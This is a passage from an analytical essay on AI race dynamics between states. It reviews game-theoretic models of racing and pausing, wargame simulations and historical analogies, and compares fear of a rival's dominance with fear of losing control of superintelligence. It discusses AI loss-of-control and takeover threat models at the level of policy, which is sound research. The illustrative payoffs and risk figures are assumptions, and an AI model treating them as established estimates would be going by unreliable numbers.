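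More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to change who wins. Decisiveness also affects whether it is dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, this knowledge raises the risk only when decisiveness is above about 6, where a lead of 0.4 wins more than nine times in ten. Below that level, it lowers the risk, because states that are far apart learn that they don't need to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues' warning that such knowledge adds to the danger therefore applies mainly to the end of a race, when everyone can see what remains to be done.

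Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser runs dangerous tests of its own. These races are closer to AI development, since the second-best laboratory can lose control of a system too. Each state takes fewer precautions in such a race because its own care protects it less.

Two cases from the Cold War illustrate the model. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly. In 1961 they learned that the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, by contrast, showed publicly that the two countries were closely matched, and the United States sped up its own delayed satellite project.

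These cases show that rivalry, including imagined rivalry, makes governments hurry, but they provide much less evidence about accidents. The atomic bomb is a better comparison because its builders had considered a specific catastrophe, the ignition of the atmosphere, and US officials continued partly because they feared Germany. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also mention Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Recklessness that develops during a race may therefore continue after it ends.

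They advised policymakers not to believe hype about fast, certain progress, since the belief alone could make states cut corners. At the time, experts expected human-level AI to be decades away. Many now expect it much sooner. If those experts are right that the path has become clearer, the race has also become more decisive, and therefore more dangerous in this model.

### The racer's own assumption

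In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman reach premise 3 without taking a position on how likely a loss of control is. They start from the racing government's expectation of a decisive military advantage and argue that, if this expectation is right, the risk is worse in two ways.

The first argument concerns severity. An AI that can overpower every military on Earth can also overpower the military of the state that built it, so it would be the worst possible system to lose control of. This is nearly true by definition, except that an AI might give its owner a decisive advantage by designing weapons that people then build and command. If it escaped, it would take its knowledge but not the weapons. Katzke and Futerman reply in effect that much of the military value of superintelligence would lie in its ability to act by itself. The exception would not apply to a state that used it that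 way.

The second concerns likelihood. To be decisive, an AI must beat the AI systems that rivals have by then, as well as today's armies. A lead that large probably requires very fast progress. If research becomes ten times faster, a six-month lead amounts to five years of progress at the present pace. Fast progress also leaves the least time to develop methods of control, and methods that work on one generation of systems may fail on a much stronger one.

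A country with far more chips than its rivals could also build a lasting lead slowly, pulling a little further ahead each year for a decade, with time to check every step. Katzke and Futerman reply in a footnote that the losing states would see the result coming and could attack the project or steal from it, and that a technology that improves slowly tends to spread across borders before anyone gets far ahead. Both replies are plausible, but a rival might not dare to attack a nuclear power, and the technology might not spread if the leader controlled the supply of chips.

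So a decisive advantage probably implies very fast progress, but not certainly. The exception does little to support the case for racing, because a country whose lead grows every year has time for precautions and less reason than anyone to skip them.

A more serious difficulty is that the argument shows only that the world in which winning is most valuable is probably also the world in which AI is hardest to control. It does not show that racing causes the danger, because progress might be just as fast if one country stayed out. To show that it does, Katzke and Futerman need the further claim that competition moves money and people from work on control to work on capabilities. They cite Armstrong and colleagues' model and a study of simulated races to support this claim.

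### Races in a seminar room

The simulations come from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which four teams, usually two governments and two technology companies, compete to develop AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn, every team divides its research effort among projects and chooses up to two policies, in secret if it wants. A facilitator then decides what happens.

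*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Most games had 8 to 12 players. Players came from AI companies, think tanks, insurance companies, university courses and student groups. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

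In the games, companies almost always began to race when research was public. They stressed safety to governments and often neglected it internally. Theft of research was one of the most common events. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same turn, and each then had to roll dice to find out whether its system was safe. Governments that were losing sometimes attacked to stop the winner from using its AI. Last-minute agreements between states were usually unsatisfactory and often broke down. The best outcomes followed years of trust-building and agreements with strict verification, though even these games typically ended with a roll of the dice.

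Players who knew about the dangers of AI raced anyway. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people work on these dangers. But players in a game risk nothing, and may race because it is more fun.

The games cannot show that racing makes a loss of control more likely, because the facilitators and the dice decided whether an AI was safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of the weaknesses. Three of the four authors had helped design the game, ran the sessions and then interpreted them. Only 17 of the 43 games had written reports. The game's design also put companies ahead of governments that did not act early, and there were no games without a race for comparison. The games can still suggest possibilities that a two-team model leaves out, such as theft that wipes out a lead or a treaty that comes too late.

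### Can a lead buy safety?

Advocates of racing accept that AI is dangerous. Rendall and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner as proposing that the United States "cash in" part of its lead during an intelligence explosion, when extra safety work would matter most.

Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this. When both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows, and takes every precaution once the lead is large enough. A country that used its lead this way would be putting safety first, so it would no longer be racing as defined here. Aschenbrenner's plan is therefore to race now and stop later. It works only if the country gains a substantial lead, keeps it, and is willing to give it up at the right moment.

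Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a substantial lead is likely. Returns to computing power and data diminish, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. Followers can also train their systems on the outputs of the leader's models, or steal the models themselves. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where the fifth level would stop the best-resourced state attackers, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. A thief who copies a finished model gets in a day what may have taken the leader a year to develop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that a large gap could still open up if AI systems find much better algorithms.

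A large gap may not make the follower cautious either. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another game-theoretic study of technology races, a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this model a wider gap increases the risk when the rivals are very hostile, since a hostile follower that is far behind has little to lose by using the technology.

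The leader in a race might also not use its lead to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want a safety regime, while the Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on aligning superintelligence, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly broke the promise. One company's record is limited evidence of what a government would do, but it shows how easily a commitment to spend resources on safety can be abandoned when those resources have other uses.

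The strongest argument for speed is that safety researchers may need the most capable systems, both to study and to use as research assistants, because what they learn from weak systems may not hold for strong ones. If so, slowing AI development also slows safety research and achieves little. This argument does not depend on any developer having a lead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true but reply that the time spent at each level still matters. Suppose 100 safety researchers have a year with each generation of AI before the next one arrives. If a race doubles the pace, they have six months and do half as much work on each generation. To make up for this, either the number of safety researchers or their productivity would have to double. That could happen, since races attract money and AI assistants might do much of the work. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect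 fierce competition to direct most people and AI labor toward making systems more capable.

They add that much safety research consists of tests and warnings, and a warning is useful only to a developer that can stop. A racing state might learn that its next system is unsafe and build it anyway. Some of the necessary work is also political. Faster computers do not speed up legislative deliberation, and a lead of a few months would be too short to pass most laws.

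### The least careful developer

Rendall and colleagues take seriously the worry that if careful states hold back, careless ones will build superintelligence first. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aimed at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They also invoke the "unilateralist's curse", which means that when many actors can each take a dangerous step and disagree about how dangerous it is, the most optimistic one decides for everybody.

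In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a situation they call Subversion, in which the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe and the laggard takes the opportunity to race. The pause then helps the state that worries less. But in their model the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two states are level, so racing to stay just ahead of a careless rival is dangerous too.

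Racing against a less careful rival may also make a state less careful itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding disasters, and find that a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocracy than against another democracy. If the United States raced because it trusted its own caution more than China's, the race would reduce that caution.

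A numerical example shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a careful state has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it races and 5 percent if it does not, while a careless rival has a 30 percent chance. If the careful state races, there is a 20 percent chance that the rival finishes first. The total risk is then

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%.

If the careful state slows down, its own risk falls, but its careless rival becomes more likely to win. The total risk stays below 14 percent as long as the rival's chance of winning is less than 36 percent. If the rival also relaxes, so that its risk falls from 30 to 20 percent, that limit rises to 60 percent. Slowing down can therefore reduce the total risk even if it makes the rival more likely to win, but only up to a limit that depends heavily on how the rival responds.

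Much of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case depends on that response. They argue that a state's own behavior affects whether its opponent races, and that a state could not plausibly be certain that its opponent will race. They are unsure what a state should do if it were certain. In their illustrative scores, a state gets 1 if both sides race and 0 if it alone holds back. Their argument is much stronger against starting a race than against continuing one that the other side will not leave.

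### What would settle the disagreement?

Some of the disputed facts can be measured, including how long precautions delay a new system and how many months the leading country is ahead. If precautions take days, a rival has to be extremely close before anyone is tempted to skip them, but if they take a year, almost any rival is close enough. Estimates of the lead should account for theft, because a country that cannot protect its models has no extra time for precautions, however fast it develops new systems.

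Researchers could also test how much safety work depends on frontier models by checking whether methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next. If the methods usually carry over, researchers can do much of the work on existing systems, and slowing down gives them more time with little downside. If the methods usually fail, that strengthens the case for keeping pace with the frontier, but also for staying longer at each step.

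It is harder to know what the governments would do. Aschenbrenner's plan would be more credible if the US government said in advance which results would make it stop, and gave someone outside the project the power to enforce this. The case against it would be stronger with evidence that a rival slows down when the leader does. It is also disputed whether China is racing. If it is not, an American race could turn China into the careless competitor that the US was trying to beat.

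## When is holding back in a state's own interest?

A government can accept that racing to build superintelligence is dangerous and still think it has to race, because it expects a rival to win if it stops. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and the public supports building it. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

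This is a good argument against stopping alone, but it doesn't show that a country should keep racing if its rival is willing to stop too. Much of the disagreement about restraint is about that second case. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple descriptions of this case.

### Two dilemmas

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, where Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) later applied it to AI in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither talked. For two states in an AI race, the payoffs might look like this, with state A's payoff first:

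| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

State A does better by racing whether B holds back (a payoff of 12 rather than 10) or races (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, though each would have got 10 if both had held back. Promising to hold back would not help, because each state would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

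The trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, differs only in what a state gets by racing alone:

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is still the best reply to a racing rival. But if B holds back, A now gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both states race and one in which both hold back, and both prefer the second.

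In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma. The trust table uses their numbers, with one correction. They gave 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to a state that races alone, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. But by their definition, a state should race if its rival races, so the state that holds back alone must do worst.

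In a trust dilemma, holding back can be a state's better choice even if it isn't certain that its rival will do the same. If *t* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*t* on average and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*), so holding back is better whenever *t* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, *t* would have to be above 50 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification can be far from perfect if mutual restraint is much better than a race.

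The two descriptions disagree about whether a state would want to go ahead and win if its rival stood aside. Katzke and Futerman think it would not, because they assume that states care above all about survival. A state that builds superintelligence risks an attack by its rivals, a loss of control and the collapse of its own political system, and if nobody else is building it, the state does not need it to survive. On that assumption, even a mild preference for avoiding these dangers is enough to make a state hold back. But a government that also wants the wealth, medicine and power that superintelligence might bring could accept a small risk to get them, so its choice depends on how large the risk is.

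### Ten percent against twenty

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government knowingly risks human extinction. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't. A Chinese superintelligence would either escape control or put the United States at China's mercy, and the American government considers these equally bad. It therefore decides to build, because that halves the chance of the worst outcome from 20 percent to 10 percent.

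The choice reverses if the chance that China builds superintelligence falls below 10 percent. At 8 percent, the United States is safer holding back, even though the technology is as dangerous as before. An agreement or better intelligence about Chinese plans could bring about that change.

If China makes the same calculation about the United States, it also sees a 10 percent risk in building superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that its rival will build it, so it builds too. Each government then learns that the other is building and becomes more convinced that it was right to build. Both have chosen sensibly, given their fears, but both would have preferred that nobody built superintelligence.

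The example works only if domination is about as bad as extinction. Suppose that the American government thinks domination is a third as bad, and that China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control. Not building then carries an expected harm of

20% × (10% + 90% × ⅓) = 8%,

measured in chances of extinction. Since this is less than the 10 percent risk of building, the United States should hold back. The example also assumes that an American project removes the danger from China completely. If China might still finish first, or build a superintelligence of its own afterwards, building is less attractive than it looks.

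### Four outcomes

Roussel and colleagues worked out more systematically when a state should pause. In their model, a leader and a laggard each choose once between pausing and racing, and the result depends on five quantities:

- **Δ, the capability gap.** This is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 if the two are equal.
- ***W*, the winner's advantage.** A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing.
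- ***C*, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence.** Both states suffer it, whoever built the system. If *C* is 5, a disaster is five times as bad as a safe win is good. (This is not the *C* that stood for the cost of interfering with a rival.)
- **σ, uncertainty.** The higher it is, the more often the weaker state wins.
- ***s*, safety.** It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racing winner has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster.

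If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)).

As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, precautions slow a state down. A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 in capability, the same amount that it gives up in safety. The expected payoff for state *i* against state *j* is

P(*i* wins) × [*s*ᵢ − (1 − *s*ᵢ)*C*] + P(*i* loses) × [*s*ⱼ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ⱼ)*C*].

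Each bracket accounts for the winner's system either working or causing a disaster. Only the winner's precautions count, because Roussel and colleagues assume the race ends as soon as one state builds a superintelligence.

Take two equal states, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both pause, each wins half the time and nobody causes a disaster, so each can expect 0.5. If one of them secretly races, its chance of winning rises to about 82 percent, and its expected payoff is

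0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) = 0.695 − 0.123*C*.

This equals 0.5 when *C* is about 1.6. Below that value, each state would break a mutual pause. Above it, neither would.

Pausing is much harder to justify when an equal rival is racing. The state that pauses wins only 18 percent of the time and still faces a 12 percent risk of disaster because its rival is rushing. If it raced too, it would win half the time, and the risk would be 15 percent. Pausing therefore gives up most of the state's chance of winning to reduce the risk by about 3 percentage points, which makes sense only if *C* is above about 8.9.

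Roussel and colleagues name four possible outcomes. With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, they occur at these values of *C*:

| Outcome | Equal states | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption: both race | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Trust: both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Subversion: leader pauses, laggard races | never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony: both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

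In Preemption, equal states face a prisoner's dilemma, where each would race whatever the other did, even though both would be better off if both paused. In Trust, they face a trust dilemma, where each would pause only if it expected the other to pause too. In Safe Harmony, each state would pause whatever the other did, so they need neither trust nor a treaty.

When one state is ahead, the two states have different thresholds for pausing. A leader that is 0.2 ahead wins 88 percent of the time if both states make the same choice, and 62 percent of the time if it pauses and the laggard races. Pausing is in its interest once *C* passes 1.4. The laggard has only a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause and can triple it by racing while the leader pauses, so it keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.6.

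With these settings, the trust dilemma disappears once the gap is larger than about 0.13, slightly less than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing. Close rivals therefore mainly need to reassure each other. If one state is clearly ahead, reassurance from the leader achieves little, because the laggard would race even if it were sure that the leader had paused. The laggard would pause only if it became more afraid of a disaster or less afraid of losing. Whether reassurance is the main task for the United States and China therefore depends partly on the size of the American lead.

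States hold back more readily when losing the race is less terrible. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, equal states keep a mutual pause once *C* reaches about 0.8, and each pauses even against a racing rival once *C* reaches about 5.9. More uncertainty also helps, because a state gains less by cutting corners when luck plays a larger part. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

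Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests, and that this becomes more likely as governments take loss of control more seriously. They cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that this is happening, though they think the scope for a moratorium is currently limited. These signs show that more people are worried, but not whether any government's *C* is nearer to 1 or to 10, and the model's result depends on that. Two of the seven researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition.

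### What the model leaves out

The "pause" in this model is closer to an agreement to develop slowly than to a moratorium. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so even if both pause, one of them builds a superintelligence, and does so with no risk. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations it affects only who builds it first.

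A real moratorium would be harder to keep. Nobody else would be building, so a state that broke it undetected would be sure to finish first, instead of having an 82 percent chance. If equal states each valued a continuing moratorium at 0.5, halfway between a safe win and a safe loss, they would keep it only if *C* were above 2.3, rather than 1.6. If they thought a moratorium no better than losing, *C* would have to be above 5.7.

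*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, uses a simpler model in which pausing does mean that nobody builds. A state whose rival has paused can either pause too, which leaves things as they are, or build, which leads to winning or to doom. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the state should build only if the chance of doom is below 10 percent. If doom is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1 percent. The post replies to Hunter Ash, who had written that the chance of doom would have to be "well north of 50%" before an agreement was feasible. In this model, that would be right only for someone who thought doom was no worse than winning is good.

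These limits don't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because nobody loses while both states pause. But how bad losing would be does affect how much the states must trust each other. Suppose the chance of doom is 10 percent and doom is 20 times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should pause if it is at least 45 percent sure that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, it has to be 71 percent sure. So if a Chinese victory would be terrible, that is a reason to demand more assurance from China, but not to race once China has stopped.

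The 15 percent figure for the danger of racing is also weakly supported. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey in which between 38 and 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster, an older survey that put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent, and typical estimates of about 5 percent for extinction. Their figure lies among these numbers but does not follow from them. The surveys also concerned AI in general, while the model requires an estimate of how much more dangerous a racing project is than a careful one.

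The threshold for *C* depends heavily on the assumed risk from racing. If that risk were 5 percent, equal states would keep a mutual pause only if *C* were above 2.9. At 30 percent, 0.6 would be enough. But the same risk figure also determines how much speed a state gains by racing, so a more dangerous race is automatically a faster one. More danger therefore makes a state less willing to pause while an equal rival races, which seems odd. The state should pause only if *C* is above 21 at a 30 percent risk, compared with 8.9 at 15 percent.

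Both states in the model also have the same *C*, but real governments may not. Suppose two equal states put *C* at 5 and 1. The less worried state will race whatever its rival does, and the more worried state, knowing this, will race too, because 5 is well below 8.9. Restraint between equals therefore depends on the less worried government. A state that wants a moratorium may gain more by sharing its evidence of the danger than by repeating that it is willing to stop. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that different beliefs would change the results and leave the question for later work.

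The model also assumes that states cannot attack each other's projects. If sabotage could limit a lone racer's chance of winning to 65 percent, equal states would keep a mutual pause once *C* reached only about 0.5. That would make restraint much easier, but a full model would also have to include the chance that sabotage started a war.

### RAND's version

Despite the title of their report, Abraham and colleagues do not conclude that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma. Two equal countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of finishing first, which is less than one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

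(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is a country's gain from accelerating alone, which is the increase in its chance of winning multiplied by the difference in value between winning and losing. If the shared cost *c* is larger than this gain, the game becomes what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the trust dilemma. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 30 percent. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is 1 but in a coordination game if it is 2.

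Roussel and colleagues' condition for a stable mutual pause rests on the same comparison. By racing while an equal rival pauses, a state raises its chance of winning by about 32 percentage points, and it has to weigh that gain against the expected damage. People who call the race a prisoner's dilemma and people who call it a trust dilemma may therefore agree about its structure and disagree only about the numbers.

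The two models differ on what a country gains by holding back when its rival is already racing. In Abraham and colleagues' model, racing is always the best reply, so nothing corresponds to Safe Harmony. The cost *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and it falls on both countries even if the careful one finishes first, so a country that holds back alone prevents no damage. In Roussel and colleagues' model, holding back alone prevents some damage, because the careful country may win, and a careful winner causes no disaster. This assumption is more plausible if the first superintelligence could stop later and more dangerous ones. If a reckless project can cause a catastrophe without winning, Abraham and colleagues' assumption is more plausible. They also note that the countries' strategies might change if the danger were greater when both accelerated.

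The cost *c* includes loss of control, the misuse of AI to make weapons, and the danger of war between great powers. A government could therefore be in a trust dilemma because it feared terrorists or a war, even if it worried little that AI would escape human control.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round. Until it does, each country earns a return every round from the AI it already has. In the example with a shared cost of 1, accelerating alone is worth 0.2 more than holding back when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as careful development earns at least 0.02 more per round before then than accelerating alone. That minimum rises to 0.2 at a 50 percent chance and 1.8 at 90 percent. In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint therefore gets harder as AGI approaches.

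But careful development may well earn less than racing, since companies that hurry have better products to sell. That difference can end mutual restraint even if the shared loss is 2 and the final prize is not worth racing for. A commercial reward of 0.09 for accelerating would be enough if the chance of AGI is 10 percent per round, while a 50 percent chance would raise the required reward to 0.8. When AGI seems distant, ordinary profits may do more to drive a race than the hope of dominating the world.

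Repetition also allows countries to punish each other. Each could develop carefully until the other accelerated, and then accelerate permanently. This threat can sustain restraint if both countries gain more from careful development than from racing and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. Each country would have to be able to detect what the other was doing, and the threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because once one country reaches AGI there is no later round in which to punish it. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also finds that risks which build up over time, including misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

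### How much risk would leaders accept?

*C* is easier to interpret when converted into a tolerance for risk. If *W* is 1, a state should prefer a gamble on victory to a certain, safe defeat as long as the chance of disaster is below 1/(1 + *C*). A *C* of 1.6 corresponds to accepting a risk of up to 38 percent, and a *C* of 8.9 to about 10 percent.

By this measure, Roussel and colleagues' conditions for restraint are not very demanding. A government that would refuse a one-in-three chance of catastrophe, even to escape defeat, should keep a mutual pause with an equal rival, and one that would refuse a one-in-ten chance should pause even if the rival races. Governments that race anyway may not believe that racing is so dangerous. If racing gave the same advantage in speed but carried only a 0.1 percent risk, equal states would break a mutual pause unless *C* were above about 390. Evidence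 about the size of the danger could therefore encourage restraint more than moral appeals to leaders who already think extinction would be terrible.

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that reasoning like the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. Taken literally, the slogan means that defeat is worse than annihilation, which would make *C* negative. Officials would not need to hold so extreme a view for the prediction to come true. An official with a *C* of 9 would think a catastrophe far worse than defeat but would still accept a 10 percent risk of one to avoid defeat.

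As a contrasting example, Hendrycks and colleagues cite Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million for the risk of igniting the atmosphere. To set that limit, Compton would have had to consider a catastrophe more than 300,000 times as bad as victory was good. In the published version of the story, he says, "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, which is nearly the opposite of the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red." Hendrycks and colleagues want the accepted risk of losing control of AI to stay near Compton's limit.

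They tell the story as fact, but the evidence for it is thin. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, published 14 years after the test in a Sunday newspaper supplement called The American Weekly. Later accounts disagree on the figure. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives three in a million, while the journalist John Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives slightly less than one in three million, a risk about nine times smaller. Nautilus also questions how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, since many of the quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

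Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. According to Bethe, there was never any chance of ignition. He told Horgan that a first calculation in 1942 had quickly reassured Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific director, but Compton never saw it and went on worrying.

Bethe may have made the matter sound more settled than it was. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment reproduced in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), suggests that Bethe was tired of the subject and played down concerns that had lingered in 1945. The best-known technical report, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, dates from 1946, after the test, and concluded that a fusion reaction in the air would always lose more energy than it could use to spread. In the worst case the ratio of lost to usable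 energy was only about 1.6. Konopinski and colleagues found that margin a little too small to be comfortable, though no bomb they were considering could produce the necessary temperature. Physicists repeated the calculation in 1951 and in the 1970s and reached the same conclusion.

The Manhattan Project took the danger seriously enough to investigate it. But the story is poor evidence that officials set a numerical limit on the risk of destroying humanity, and no evidence that they would have given up the bomb if the calculated risk had exceeded that limit. Compton's limit is better read as a proposal for how careful people should be than as a precedent.

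The heads of today's AI companies accept far more risk than that, by their own estimates. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the danger from AI at 10 percent or more, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero". Their companies continue to build more powerful systems. They may think the benefits are worth the risk. They may also expect somebody else to build superintelligence if they don't, as the American government does in Katzke and Futerman's example.

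Leaders may also weigh the risk differently from the countries they lead. A commenter on the post wrote that rapid progress toward superintelligence could let an individual live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The post's author doubted that most government officials think this way but allowed that company heads might. Roussel and colleagues mention that an American president faces an election every four years and may put winning it ahead of the country's long-term interests.

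A leader's decision to race could come from any of these motives, but their response to a credible offer of mutual restraint would help distinguish them. Leaders who race only because they expect others to should accept the offer, even if they think the risk is modest. Those who refuse either think the risk is very small or want the prize enough to gamble.

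## What does fear of an accident add to fear of being dominated?

A government may fear that a rival will control the superintelligence it builds, or that nobody will. Either fear is a reason to want the project stopped, but the two fears differ in most other ways.

| | Fear of domination | Fear of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Does it depend on the rival's intentions? | Yes | No, only on its skill and care |
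| Can promises or shared benefits remove it? | Yes, if they are credible | No |
| Do the rival's allies share it? | Less than its enemies do | Yes |
| Does the rival share it? | No | Yes, if it recognizes the danger |
| Can shared safety knowledge reduce it? | No, and may increase it | Yes |
| By when must one act? | Before the rival can use its advantage | Before the system can resist correction |

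### Who has cause to object?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Russia cannot trust the promise. A treaty that gave Russia a share in running the system might solve that problem, but it would not reduce the risk of an accident. A government that sincerely plans to use superintelligence to cure cancer and give the medicine away could still lose control of the system.

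Hendrycks and Khoja add that if a state began an intelligence recursion, "even allies would justifiably be gravely concerned", because a loss of control would threaten them too. Britain and Japan have lived with American military superiority for decades, but their friendship with Washington would not protect them from a runaway AI. They are not entirely safe from domination either. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. Allies also supply some of the chips and machinery that an American project needs, so their objections might influence the United States more than a rival's threats would.

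A state racing to build superintelligence shares its rivals' interest in avoiding an accident. Rivals can therefore try to persuade it to stop by showing it good evidence of danger, rather than threatening it, which would give it a reason to hide the project. But a rival's warnings are easy to dismiss, because the rival would want the project stopped even if there were no risk of an accident. The warnings are more convincing if the racing state's own engineers can check the evidence, or if the rival accepts the limits it recommends.

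Fear of an accident also requires earlier action. A country that fears only domination could risk waiting until its rival starts turning superintelligence into weapons, relying on its own nuclear weapons in the meantime. If it also fears an accident, it has to act while people can still correct the system, perhaps before recursive self-improvement begins and before anyone has evidence that something is going wrong.

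### How the fears add up

Suppose a government thinks domination by a rival would be a third as bad as human extinction, and domination by an ally a hundredth as bad. Suppose also that losing control means extinction. This last assumption is too pessimistic, since an AI that nobody controls might still behave well. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) allows for this possibility. The table shows the expected harm to this government if another state builds superintelligence, with extinction counted as 100.

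| Chance of losing control | Harm from an accident | Harm from a rival's domination | Total if a rival builds it | Total if an ally builds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 33 | 34 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 40 | 11 |
| 25% | 25 | 25 | 50 | 26 |
| 50% | 50 | 17 | 67 | 51 |
| 90% | 90 | 3 | 93 | 90 |

If a rival builds the system, the expected harm is at least 33 however low the risk of an accident, so the government can object without first deciding whether anyone can control a superintelligence. If an ally builds it, almost all of the expected harm comes from a possible accident, and the government has little reason to object when that risk is 1 percent. In either case, whether to act also depends on the drawbacks of acting.

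The two fears also weaken each other. A government that puts the chance of losing control at 90 percent has little reason to fear its rival winning the race, because the rival would probably lose control too. For the same reason, the government has little to gain from winning. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a full-throttle recursion to escape control, and they also warn that it could give one state a monopoly on power. Both can be true, but if they are right about control, the monopoly is a much smaller worry.

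Now suppose the racer values winning as much as its rival dreads being dominated, and each counts a third as much as extinction. Compared with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, the racer gains by going ahead only if the chance of losing control is below 25 percent. Above 25 percent, the rival fears an accident more than domination, and a racer that agreed with its rival about the danger would stop without being threatened.

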